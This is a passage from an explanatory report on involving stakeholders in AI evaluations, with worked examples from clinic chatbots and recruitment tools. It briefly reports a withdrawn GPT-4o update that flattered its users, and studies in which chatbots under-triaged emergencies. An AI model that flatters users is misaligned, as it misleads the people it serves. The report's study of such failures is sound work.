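The developer's role is the hardest to decide. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out that private companies hold much of the expertise and data needed to build tests, but also benefit when their models do well. An evaluation that excluded the developer would miss faults the developer already knows about, so the developer should explain the system and someone else should set the pass mark.

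Affected people can disagree with experts without being misinformed. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) cites earlier research in which the public's ideas of fairness often differed from those AI experts use. Jabbour and colleagues give the example of software that removes offensive posts. The group a post targets may find it much more offensive than other readers do, so if one group labeled all the posts in a test, the results would reflect that group's view.

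A biased participant can still be right. A nurse who fears for her job may exaggerate the chatbot's faults, but she may be the only person who knows that patients ring the front desk whenever they don't understand a reply. The clinic can deal with her bias by also hearing from people with the opposite interest and checking her claim against the phone records.

Jauhar and colleagues borrow the idea of an "hourglass" from the political theorist Jon Elster's work on how countries write constitutions. Many people take part at the beginning and the end, and a smaller group does the technical work in between. In an evaluation, a broad group would help decide what success means, specialists would build and run the tests, and the broad group would return to examine the results. The main reason for leaving the technical stage to specialists is that other people would need a lot of training before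 they could contribute to it.

People who commented on a draft of the study objected that every group may have something to add at every stage, and that nobody can tell in advance what a participant knows. Jauhar and colleagues partly agree. They treat the hourglass as guidance and make an exception for urgent concerns, such as bias that enters when engineers turn raw data into inputs for a model.

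Evaluations need a similar exception for grading. When testers decide halfway through that a vague reply about chest pain counts as "partly correct", they are judging how much risk is acceptable, and they should tell patients and clinicians.

*Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) recommends involving affected people before anyone has chosen the metrics, which is earlier than many organisations would like, and giving them a role in deciding whether the system should exist. Once a clinic has signed a contract for a chatbot, patients can influence how the clinic uses it but probably not whether the clinic has one.

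### Who usually gets left out

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 practical tools for responsible AI, such as checklists, questionnaires and fairness tests, and recorded whom each tool was for and which stage of a project it dealt with. Only 82 came with any evidence that someone had tried them out, and in some cases that evidence was a hypothetical example.

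Many of those 82 tools served more than one group: 64 were for developers, 44 for designers, 15 for the leaders of organisations, 9 for end users and 8 for the communities a system affects. Only 14 dealt with the earliest stage, when an organisation asks whether AI would improve on what it does now. None of those 14 was for end users, and only one, Microsoft's Community Jury, was for affected communities. Most of the tools for affected communities dealt with monitoring, when the system may already have harmed them.

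The review does not cover regulators, because Kuehnert and colleagues left out tools meant for governments. A missing tool also does not prove that nobody was consulted, since a manager can call a patients' group without a toolkit. But other evidence from industry is consistent with the review's findings. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, found that companies mostly bring in end users after the fact to evaluate a product and spot problems, not to shape its design or governance.

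*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) collects 131 AI projects in which stakeholders had some documented way to influence decisions. Participants most often helped define the problem (85 projects), govern the system (72) or evaluate it (57). They rarely took part in the stages in between, when the model was trained (16) or developed (9).

These counts show that organisations can involve affected people early, even with few tested tools. They don't show how common early involvement is, because Mushkani included only projects with real participation, mainly in public, civic and humanitarian work. The counts are therefore compatible with the findings of Kuehnert and colleagues, who found almost nothing to help affected people at the start of a project.

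The collection also shows a geographical gap. North America and Europe account for 65 of the 131 projects, compared with 16 in Africa, 11 in Asia and 7 in Latin America. Some of that gap comes from the search, which relied mainly on English and German web pages, and Mushkani warns against treating the collection as a census. Still, anyone looking for a precedent in Asia would find far fewer documented cases.

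### Four views of who should decide

People who agree on who should participate may still disagree about who should make the final decision. Each of the main views is right about some systems, depending largely on who would be harmed by a wrong decision.

One view is that technical experts should do the evaluation, because measurement is hard and most people cannot see mistakes in it. For example, few patients would notice that a confidence threshold was tested on the same cases used to choose it, which makes it look better than it would on new cases. Some tests, such as those that check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, also need rare skills.

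Experts are better at preventing technical mistakes than at preventing a test from measuring the wrong thing. In the UK chatbot study, the poor results appeared only when members of the public used the models, which is a reason to include the public in tests but not to let them set the criteria. The better argument for letting them set criteria is that some criteria have no technical answer. For example, experts can measure whether a system reaches 76% reliability, but they can't determine by measurement whether that is good enough.

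Others would leave the decision to the organisation that pays for the system, because that organisation knows its budget and alternatives, can act on the findings, and cannot blame a committee if it decides alone. Jabbour and colleagues describe a hospital buyer who wants to know about clinicians' time, patients' outcomes and running costs, which a score for summary quality would not show.

This works well when the organisation is also harmed by mistakes. If software drafts bad letters, for example, the organisation loses the hours its staff spend rewriting them. The rail operator will notice if its tool recommends a poor controller, because that person will do the job badly. But it is unlikely to learn of a good applicant whom the tool ranked too low, so it could conclude from its own experience that the tool works well even while applicants are losing jobs unfairly.

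The same difference affects how much an organisation will spend on participation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that cities should compare the cost of involving people with the cost of harmful deployments. On that reasoning, participation pays for itself if

d × L > K,

where d is the reduction in the chance of a harmful deployment, L is the loss such a deployment would cause, and K is the cost of involving people. Suppose a patient panel costs £6,000 and a harmful deployment would cost £200,000, of which £40,000 would fall on the clinic. Counting everyone's losses, the panel needs to reduce the chance of harm by only 3 percentage points. If the clinic counts only its own, the panel must reduce it by 15 points, so the clinic might turn down a panel that is well worth having.

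Organisations can also underestimate their own losses. Jauhar and colleagues describe how the Delhi government decided alone to install surveillance systems in classrooms. Teachers and parents resisted, and opponents challenged the decision in the High Court. Neither Kuehnert and colleagues nor Mushkani measured d, so their reviews don't show how much harm participation prevents.

One view is that people who bear a risk they did not choose have a right to influence it, whether or not their involvement improves the system. Critics reply that the public lacks expertise. *The urban right to AI* answers that residents would decide the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and experts would set the technical parameters within those limits.

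That answer deals with expertise better than with representation. Twelve patients who are free on a Tuesday afternoon cannot speak for everyone, and a well-organised faction can take over a panel. A panel can also harm other patients by rejecting a chatbot that would have shortened waiting times, and those patients would have had no more say in the panel's decision than in the manager's.

Public authorities have a better claim to act for people who do not take part. *Power to the People?* (Birhane and colleagues, 2022) argues that democratic institutions and laws are the right place to settle some values, and that participation run by private organisations cannot replace democratic politics. A regulator can also make rules that bind every organisation, including those that would never convene a panel.

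Thurnherr and colleagues cite a study of nine auditing regimes in other industries, which found that government bodies, or private auditors they appointed, tended to be more involved where risks were high and information was sensitive. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that public bodies write the tests for whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because writing them may require classified information. For tests that don't need secret information, they suggest that governments fund several outside groups and perhaps require companies to develop some tests themselves.

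But public authorities can be slow, and Jabbour and colleagues note that policymakers do not always understand how the models work. No regulator could examine every clinic's chatbot, and if it tried, patients would wait longer for the good ones.

The consequences of a mistake are therefore a better guide than any of these views alone. When the organisation would bear them and could quickly reverse the decision, it can reasonably decide with its experts. When a mistake would harm people who cannot easily avoid the system, those people should help set the criteria. When the harm could be severe and spread well beyond the organisation's staff and customers, a public authority should set the limits.

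### How much say to give

The role of stakeholders on the list can range from receiving a leaflet to being able to stop the launch. The table sets out four levels of participation and the case for each.

| Level | What participants can do | Case for it at low stakes | Case for it at high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Learn what the system does and how it performed | Cheap, and often enough if people can opt out | Every other level depends on it, and it may be all that is possible when tests must stay secret |
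| Consulted | Give opinions that the organisation may reject | Finds everyday problems quickly | Reaches many more people than a panel can |
| Setting criteria jointly | Help decide what to measure and what counts as a pass | Worthwhile for staff who will have to check the output | Those who bear the harm help decide how much is acceptable |
| Holding a veto | Stop the deployment | Rarely justified, since one objector could block a minor improvement | Protects people from severe or irreversible harm that they cannot avoid |

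Publishing the results informs people only if they can understand them. Jauhar and colleagues give the example of the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy that would mean nothing to most users. The clinic could instead tell patients how many out of every 1,000 people with a real emergency the chatbot would advise to stay at home.

Consultation suits low stakes because it is quick and leaves responsibility with the organisation. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) reviewed 59 studies that used imagined futures to explore technology and found that consultation was the most common level of participation, used in 21 of them. Its weakness at high stakes is that the organisation can ignore whatever it doesn't want to hear, and the consultation can end up being only for show. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a partial check with a rubric that separately grades whether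 the team engaged the relevant stakeholders and how much of their input reached the final testing.

Setting criteria jointly takes more resources, because participants need time, explanations, often pay, and a way to settle disagreements. Jauhar and colleagues suggest that if a group votes on software that looks for cancer in scans, medical professionals' votes should count for more than ethicists' votes. That makes sense for judging whether the software read a scan correctly, but less sense for deciding how many false alarms are worth one extra cancer found, because the patients would go through the unnecessary biopsies.

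A veto gives participants the most protection, and it requires the organisation to persuade them rather than just listen to them. Few communities have had a veto over AI. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that most participatory projects assume AI will be used and ask people only how to improve it. It treats communities that decided whether to use AI as exceptions.

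Other fields have more experience with vetoes. Jauhar and colleagues point to India's 2013 land acquisition law, which requires the consent of 80% of affected families for certain acquisitions for private companies. Families can block a project only if more than a fifth of them withhold consent. A similar threshold in AI evaluation would stop one opponent from deciding for everyone else.

A veto can also be limited to particular failures. The clinic's patient panel might be able to stop the launch if the chatbot misses more emergencies than a limit agreed beforehand with the clinicians, but only advise on tone, layout and opening hours. The panel could then block a dangerous chatbot without also being able to reject a safe one over its writing style.

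## What each group asks and how to turn it into criteria

A patient panel can stop a launch over missed emergencies only if someone has already decided what counts as a missed emergency and how many are too many. People rarely state their concerns that precisely. A manager asks whether a tool will save time, and a job applicant asks whether it will give her a fair chance, but evaluators can't test either question as worded.

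In the invented example, a rail operator with 1,000 staff recruits rail operations controllers, a safety-critical job, for 20 regions. Many people apply and HR has little time. The tool the operator is considering would rank applicants and predict how well each would do in the job, and a chatbot would answer HR staff's questions about the applicants.

The table gives one question from each group. The questions about rework, blame and fairness are adapted from Holmes and colleagues. The other questions and all the indicators are illustrative.

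| Group | Question | Construct | Indicator | Where to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Does the tool rank the same person in the same place each time? | Consistency | Share of applicants who move on or off the shortlist when the ranking runs again | On a computer |
| Business leaders | Is it saving time or creating rework? | Productivity | Staff hours per shortlist that the hiring manager accepts | In real use |
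| Users (HR screeners) | Will I get the blame when the ranking is wrong? | Accountability | Share of disputed decisions in which the person held responsible had the time and authority to change the result | In real use |
| Domain experts (experienced controllers) | Does it pick people who can cope with a disrupted railway? | Job relevance | Agreement between the ranking and controllers' own ratings of past applicants | On a computer, once controllers have done the rating |
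| Affected people (applicants) | Do people like me get a fair chance? | Fairness | Gap between groups in the share who reach the final shortlist | Partly on a computer, but finally in real use |
| Regulators | Does a person really make the decision? | Human oversight | Share of rejected applicants whose application a person opened first | In real use |

A developer can rerun a ranking a hundred times overnight, but testing the software alone can't show whether a screener opens the applications at the bottom of the list, because that depends on how many she has to review that day.

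Fairness needs both kinds of test. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, an algorithm's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699 on a measure where higher is fairer. The score was 0.791 after recruiters reviewed the recommendations, compared with 0.813 for manual searching. But people don't always improve on a biased tool. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a race-biased AI chose its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, while people without AI help chose equally across groups. The rail operator would therefore have to measure fairness on the shortlists its staff produce.

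### From concerns to a Context Brief

Holmes and colleagues use the term "context specification" for turning such questions into things an evaluator can observe. It comes before anyone chooses a test, and it has four parts.

1. **Inputs.** The team collects what the organisation already has on paper. At the rail operator this includes the organisation chart, hiring figures, the vendor's documentation, procurement papers and the emails that led to the review.
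2. **Elicitation.** The team finds out what matters to people through interviews, workshops, surveys and document review. It maps the current hiring process and sketches where the tool's output would go. It also sets up a mock trial to see how selected HR staff use the scores and chatbot under realistic conditions.
3. **Systematisation.** The team groups and filters what it heard and gives each concern a name and a definition. "We just take the top ten" and "I'd need a good reason to overrule it" might both come under over-reliance.
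4. **Preliminary operationalisation.** The team lists what it could observe for each construct and describes how the tool might bring about the outcome. Holmes and colleagues call that description a linking mechanism. For example, the ranking determines which applications a screener reads first, and if she runs out of time, a strong applicant in fortieth place goes unread.

The result is a Context Brief, which describes the people involved, the decision points, the constraints, the linking mechanisms and the remaining uncertainties. It also maps each concern to a construct and an indicator, and notes which evidence must come from real use.

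In the rail operator's sample brief, HR may accept, override or escalate a ranking, and staff are beginning to trust the top-ranked candidates by default. The uncertainties include how often staff override the ranking and in which direction, whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application, and whether anyone records the overrides. According to the brief, the selection criteria also may not match the skills a controller needs in a disruption.

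A Context Brief does not contain final metrics or pass levels, so an organisation could finish one without making any of the choices that people are likely to dispute.

The rail operator is invented, so the example can show what a brief might look like but not whether writing one leads to better decisions. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs trials in real deployments, in more than one sector and with real limits on time, staff and money.

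### What documents leave out

An evaluator can learn from documents what the policy is, what the vendor promised and which laws apply, but seldom how staff get around the rules or what pressure they are under.

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) shows how much conversation can add. The researchers interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI in hiring. One used it to summarise interviews for the hiring manager. Anyone could check the summaries against the full transcripts, but he said people very rarely did. Another recruiter said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved. A recruitment director said he had found an item that did not belong in an AI-written scoring rubric. His team had missed it because it was seventh on the list.

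Interviewees also described pressure that would probably not appear in a procurement file. One company had made it a corporate goal for every department to use AI to be more productive. Another recruiter said colleagues used AI to polish candidates' résumés before sending them to employers, which backfired when the candidates arrived for interview.

Yet most of the recruiters said they were in control. The one who advanced applicants "almost blindly" reasoned that the bot did only what she told it to. Interviews are therefore better for finding out what people do than how much a tool influences them. Surati and colleagues asked participants to reconstruct their most recent hire, and an evaluator can do the same. "What did you open first?" is a better question than "Do you rely on the tool?", and the evaluator can compare the screener's answer with the software's logs.

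The difference also affects the regulator's question in the table. European data protection law emphasises a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. A recruiter could truthfully say she made the decision, even if AI wrote the job description and rubric and summarised the interview.

The 22 recruiters may not be typical. The researchers approached 560 people, and three of those who took part withheld details because of company policy.

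Each role also needs its own questions. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* includes an interview guide for outside assessors, with questions such as these, slightly reworded:

- **Leaders:** What alternatives without AI did you consider? What would make you shut the system down?
- **Designers**, who translate the organisation's need into a technical problem: How did you explore and document the real-world problem?
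- **Developers:** How did you choose the metrics? How does the model perform for different groups?
- **Staff who pilot and install the system:** How did you decide it was ready? How will you know when to withdraw it?
- **Users:** How do you use the output to make a decision? Did you take part in the design or the trials?
- **Affected communities:** How could this model affect you? How can you give the organisation your views?

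The researchers tried the guide on two projects. At a large private firm, they interviewed four employees about a tool for tagging business documents. Its designer said the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for", and another employee said the project came about because the business was eager to show it was doing something with AI. The firm never deployed the tool. Asking the intended users at the start what they needed might have saved the firm the work of building it.

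The other project was a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. One user found the questions so unlike her usual way of thinking that she doubted her answers were useful, and she thought people who needed housing might not understand the questions. The researchers interviewed no one from an affected community in either pilot, so the questions for those communities are the least tested part of the guide. An evaluator at the rail operator would do better to ask an applicant what happened the last time she applied for a job than to ask how a model could affect her.

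### The place of this step in the CIRCLE cycle

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) sets out in full a six-stage framework that appeared in February 2026. The first stage is context specification. Each stage ends with a document that the next one uses.

| Stage | What the evaluators do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Turn stakeholders' concerns into constructs | Context Brief |
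| Identify | Choose methods, test scenarios and participants | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Run the trials with people and the system | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Connect what happened to the constructs | Findings report |
| Learn | Explain the findings to the people who will act on them | Insights brief for stakeholders |
| Extend | Watch for changes after launch | Monitoring plan |

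Schwartz and colleagues use the example of a school considering a chatbot to follow one concern through the cycle. Teachers, school leaders and the community worry about over-reliance, which the evaluators define as teachers and students deferring to the chatbot instead of using their own judgement. The evaluators then look for behaviour that would reveal it, such as how often a teacher checks AI-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes. After launch, the school monitors the same behaviour.

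Under the framework, evaluators do much of the work on scoring rules in the fourth stage, when they analyse their results. If those results will decide whether a system goes into use, the evaluators should set the indicator and pass level in the second stage.

The full cycle is slower and more expensive than running automated tests, and Schwartz and colleagues accept that many teams may be unable to complete it alone. A small clinic could still write a two-page brief and test the two or three constructs that matter most.

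### Two questions taken to a pass level

The next table turns two of the rail operator's concerns into criteria that the tool could pass or fail. The pass levels and all the figures for the operator below are illustrative.

| Step | Is it saving time or creating rework? | Are staff over-relying on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Productivity: the staff time it takes to produce a usable shortlist | Over-reliance: accepting the tool's recommendation when it is wrong |
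| Indicator | Hours per accepted shortlist, including checking and redoing | Share of planted errors that screeners leave uncorrected |
| Illustrative pass level | At least 20% fewer hours than now | At most 20% uncorrected, and at most 10% of sound recommendations rejected |
| Source of evidence | A pilot in some regions while others keep the old process | A rehearsal with past applications and normal deadlines |

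#### Rework

The hours needed for an accepted shortlist are

H = s + c + q × w,

where s is the time spent screening, c the time spent checking the tool's output, q the share of shortlists that hiring managers send back, and w the time it takes to redo one. The formula assumes that nobody has to redo a shortlist twice.

Suppose screening now takes 36 hours, and managers send back 10% of shortlists, which take 40 hours each to redo. The total is 40 hours. With the tool, screening falls to 14 hours, but staff spend 8 hours checking, and managers send back 25% of shortlists, which take 32 hours each to redo. The new total is

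H = 14 + 8 + 0.25 × 32 = 30 hours,

a saving of 25%, so the tool passes. A vendor that counted only screening time would report a saving of 61%. If managers sent back half the shortlists, the total would be 38 hours and the tool would fail, even though screening would be just as quick.

The operator could base the 20% level on the price of the licence. If the licence costs as much as six staff hours per vacancy, the operator loses money on any saving below 15%, and it might add five percentage points to cover training and disruption.

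Staff estimates of time saved are a poor substitute for timing the work. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that AI could save 60% of the day, while another had seen no large increase in anyone's placements. A third found that writing a precise enough prompt could take longer than reading the material herself. Recruiters also spent time checking whether AI-polished applications came from real people. Some of that checking would be needed even without the operator's tool, so the pilot needs regions that keep the old process for comparison.

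#### Over-reliance

Holmes and colleagues start from the concern that employees may over-rely on the tool and lose critical skills, which are two separate constructs. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as a failure of judgement in a particular instance and dependency as a pattern that develops with extended use. Either can occur without the other, and both can erode skills. The operator could test for lost skills separately by having screeners assess applications without the tool before launch and again six months later.

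Over-reliance is a behaviour, so a questionnaire about trust won't measure it. A screener may distrust the ranking and follow it anyway because she has 300 applications to get through.

Software can log the override rate automatically, but this alternative doesn't distinguish correct overrides from mistaken ones. Suppose two screeners each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrides 60. The first overrides 55 wrong recommendations and 5 sound ones, while the second overrides 10 wrong ones and 50 sound ones. Both have an override rate of 6%, but the first accepts 45% of the wrong recommendations and the second accepts 90%.

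*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same distinction, defining over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A person who relies on a system appropriately avoids both. The illustrative criterion therefore has two limits, because with only the first, a screener could pass by rejecting everything.

To apply the criterion, the operator has to know which recommendations are wrong, and in live hiring it usually doesn't. A test could use past applications instead, so that no current applicant loses a job because of it. Experienced controllers would rate the applications without seeing the tool's ranking. The evaluators would keep the cases on which the controllers agreed and plant 60 clear misrankings among several hundred ordinary recommendations. This test would cover only clear errors, and staff may be more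 careful in a rehearsal than on a busy workday.

A screener who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a process with more than one step, typically one in which people decide first, then see the AI's advice and may change their minds. This shows how the advice affected them, but deciding first is also a safeguard that hurried screeners would probably skip. The operator could instead give the same applications to a second group of screeners without the ranking and compare the two groups' mistakes. How often the second group overlooks a strong applicant would also be a good basis for the 20% limit.

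Sixty planted errors give only a rough estimate. If screeners left 12 uncorrected, the measured rate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32%. To be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 20%, the operator would need to see no more than 5 uncorrected errors, assuming the cases were independent.

### A system that passes for recruiters and fails for applicants

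A tool can meet one group's criterion at another group's expense. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that interviews job applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and gives recruiters a report on each applicant's skills. In one of their two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 25,536 of 34,493 applicants for a junior software job to a process that began with an AI interview, and the rest to ordinary screening. Recruiters then chose 35 people from each group for an interview with a hiring manager, who did not know which process each person had come through.

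| Whose question | What the experiment found |
|---|---|
| Recruiters: does it find better candidates? | 54% of shortlisted candidates passed the final interview, against 34% under ordinary screening |
| Business leaders: does it save staff time? | An estimated 82 hours of recruiters' work instead of 160 |
| Applicants: is it worth my time? | About 4,170 hours of AI interviews, or 53 hours for each recruiter hour saved |

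Three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview did not complete it. About 6,400 did, competing for 35 places on the shortlist. For every person who reached the hiring manager, applicants spent a combined total of around 119 hours in AI interviews. Under ordinary screening, each applicant spent a few minutes uploading a résumé.

The benefit to recruiters is less certain than the disadvantage to applicants. The difference in pass rates is based on only 70 shortlisted people and has a wide margin of error, although the other experiment, which covered four jobs, found a similar gain. Aka and colleagues had no data on how well anyone later did the job, and two of them are affiliated with the company that makes the system.

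Applicants might still prefer the AI interview if it gave them a chance to show skills their résumés didn't show. In the experiment, people who ranked higher on the AI's score than on their résumé score tended to be younger and less experienced. An applicant's criterion could reflect both concerns, for instance by limiting AI interviews to people with at least a 1-in-10 chance of meeting the hiring manager, compared with roughly 1 in 180 under this system.

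A brief based only on conversations with HR would probably have recorded the 78 hours saved and left out the 4,170. Even then, an evaluator could have noticed the problem from the completion rate, because three-quarters of the people invited had in effect declined.

### How the step goes wrong

The most common problem is probably a construct so vague that almost any result fits it. Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance among specialists in their 22 studies and no agreed way to measure it, so two vendors could both report good results and mean different things. An evaluator can check a definition before the trial by asking two colleagues to score the same ten recorded sessions separately. If they often disagree about which sessions show over-reliance, the definition needs more work.

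Organisations often choose a metric because it is already available. The rail operator might use the vendor's fairness score, a trust survey or the override rate. If the metric improves but the original complaint persists, it isn't measuring what people complained about. The team can check for this earlier by describing the failure that worries people most and working out what the metric would show if it happened. For example, if every screener approved the top ten names without reading an application, a trust survey might still produce an excellent score.

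Poor internal documents cause problems earlier. Holmes and colleagues note that organisations' records on AI are often incomplete, inaccurate or out of date. People also leave or forget. The housing project in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* had gone through three versions of its development team, and one user struggled to recall work from much earlier. The usual sign of poor documents is that staff don't recognise their own job in the process map, and another is an indicator that nobody can calculate. If the rail operator's software doesn't record overrides, for example, someone has to add that record before the pilot begins.

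A busy team may ask a language model what HR staff or applicants would worry about. Holmes and colleagues allow this as a lightweight option when a team has limited access to people. But a model misses the operator's unwritten habits and may also be biased about the decision. The models tested for *BiasLab* uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring, so the paper advises organisations not to rely on a model's assessment when deciding whether to adopt it.

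A brief written this way can look thorough because it lists a sensible concern for every group, but it doesn't give their sources. For each concern, the team should be able to name the role of the person who raised it and the date of the conversation. The team can also show the list to three screeners and ask what is missing. If they immediately mention an omission, such as the spreadsheet everyone keeps because the official system is too slow, the team needs to do more interviews.

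## Testing with users and domain experts

The rail operator has decided that screeners may leave at most 20% of planted errors uncorrected. The design of the test limits what the operator can learn. If experts grade the tool's output, the operator learns whether the rankings are sensible but not whether screeners would notice a bad one.

| Design | What people do | What it can show | What it misses |
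|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rubric | Experts grade outputs against a written list | Whether the output is accurate, complete and safe | What users do with the output |
| Preference vote | People pick the better of two outputs | Which system people like more | Whether either is good enough |
| Three-way comparison | People work alone, the AI works alone, and people work with the AI | Whether the combination beats either one | What happens after months of use |
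| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the AI, or for which tasks | How much difference the AI makes | People and tasks that stay out of the trial |
| Follow-up without the AI | People who have used the AI work without it | Whether they gained or lost skill | How much the AI helps while they have it |

The designs can overlap. A three-way comparison is often also a randomised trial, and either can end with a follow-up.

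### Expert rubrics

A rubric lists what a good output must contain or avoid and how to score each item. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) used one in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* to grade how chatbots handle a patient's first messages. They wrote four cases that seem harmless at first. In one, the patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal diabetes, a skipped insulin dose and abnormal breathing, which together suggest a life-threatening complication.

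In July 2026 they ran the cases on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each model handled each case twice, once without instructions and once with a short instruction to ask about urgency before giving advice. Without the instruction, the first reply in 9 of 12 conversations gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything. With it, none did. Counting behaviour like this leaves graders less room for opinion than rating "helpfulness" from 1 to 5.

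But a reply can meet a countable criterion and still miss an important question. With the instruction, all 12 first replies asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, so a clinic that scored only the number of questions would have passed them all. In the vomiting case, however, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication, which would have revealed the danger.

The rubric's four parts also matched the instruction's four steps, so the higher scores partly show that the models followed the instruction. Hua and colleagues present the work as a demonstration, and four cases can't show how often real patients would get such replies.

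Experts may disagree about a grade for good reasons. Hua and colleagues accept that some early advice can be reasonable, so one doctor might pass a reply that another would fail. Evaluators will see these disagreements only if at least two experts grade the same outputs, and even then a high rate of agreement can mislead them.

Suppose two clinicians each pass 94% of a chatbot's conversations. If they chose which ones to fail at random, they would still agree on 0.94² + 0.06², or about 89%, of conversations. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

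κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the clinicians agree on 90% of conversations, κ is only about 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agree on the many good conversations but rarely on which ones are dangerous.

When two clinicians grade a conversation differently, the remedy depends on why they disagree. If they interpret an item differently, the evaluators should rewrite it. If one clinician missed a symptom, the two can discuss the case and grade it again. If they agree on the facts but differ over how much risk is acceptable, averaging their scores would hide a choice that the clinic's leaders and patients should make. For failures that would block a launch, the clinic could count a conversation as failed when either clinician fails it, and accept some false alarms.

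Even when experts agree, their labels may not predict real outcomes because, as Schwartz and Waters (2026) point out in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, experts often label outputs out of context. In an example from Hua and colleagues, ChatGPT asks a vomiting patient about major medical conditions only at the end of a long reply. A clinician grading the reply would read to the end, but a sick patient might not.

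### Preference votes

Preference votes are quicker because nobody has to write a rubric. People see two outputs and choose one, which works well for qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to define, such as a reassuring tone. But the result is only relative, so a chatbot could win 70% of votes against another dangerous chatbot and still be dangerous.

People can also vote only on what they notice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians found clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three chatbots favourably and saw little difference between them. The lay group was small, young and well educated, so a broader group might have answered differently. But if laypeople can't see differences in accuracy, they will vote based on other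 qualities, which could include flattery. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users.

### People, AI and the two together

A three-way comparison can show whether a problem lies in the model or in how people use it. In the clearest example, a UK chatbot study by Bean and colleagues, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on their own but only about a third of the time when people used them. This suggests that nearly all of the problem lay in the conversation.

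The models alone recommended the right course of action 56% of the time, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from AAFP, an American association of family doctors. People using the models chose it 44% of the time, no better than the control group. The gap between the model alone and the model with a user was therefore 12 percentage points on this measure, compared with about 60 on the other.

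A clinic should give more weight to the second measure, because the chatbot is meant to help patients decide whether to come in. On that measure, both the models and the interface needed improvement. The participants were acting out written scenarios, and patients might describe real symptoms better or worse.

The models in that study are now out of date, and no later study appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. The closest tests did not include human users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports 960 responses from a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers made 16 versions of each. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. When relatives or friends in a borderline case played down the symptoms, the tool's advice shifted, mostly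 towards less urgent care.

In a reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failures to the format of the test's questions. Neither work can show whether members of the public now make better decisions with a chatbot than without one.

How much an AI system helps probably depends on who uses it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a language model named the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know more than most patients about which findings matter, so a clinic shouldn't expect its patients to benefit as much.

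An average gain can also hide new mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions without being told that the model's answers and citations were wrong on some questions. The paper reports that the model improved the physicians' accuracy but also led to false reliance.

Suppose physicians answer 70% of questions correctly alone, and the model answers 86% correctly. If the physicians always follow the model, their accuracy rises by 16 percentage points. But on the 14% of questions that the model gets wrong, their accuracy falls from perhaps 70% to zero. A deployer should therefore ask for separate results for the cases the model got right and the cases it got wrong.

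Some studies test people and AI separately but never together. In *MentalHospital* (2026), 12 models, 8 psychiatric experts and 14 trainees worked in the same virtual clinic. The experts scored 37 percentage points higher than the strongest medical model on objective measures of competence, but the best models received higher ratings for expressed empathy. A clinician working with a model might not have both strengths, and the UK study shows why the pair should be tested together.

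### Trials of speed with and without AI

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) randomised tasks instead of people. Their trial included 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on their projects.

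The programmers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The computer equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that job. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Over 246 tasks, the researchers estimated

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

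adjusted for how difficult the programmers had expected each task to be. A negative S means that AI saved time.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. AI instead increased their time by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the trial, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

These programmers' predictions for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is much harder to observe because nobody does the same task both ways. Outside experts did worse, with economists predicting a 39% time saving and machine-learning researchers predicting 38%.

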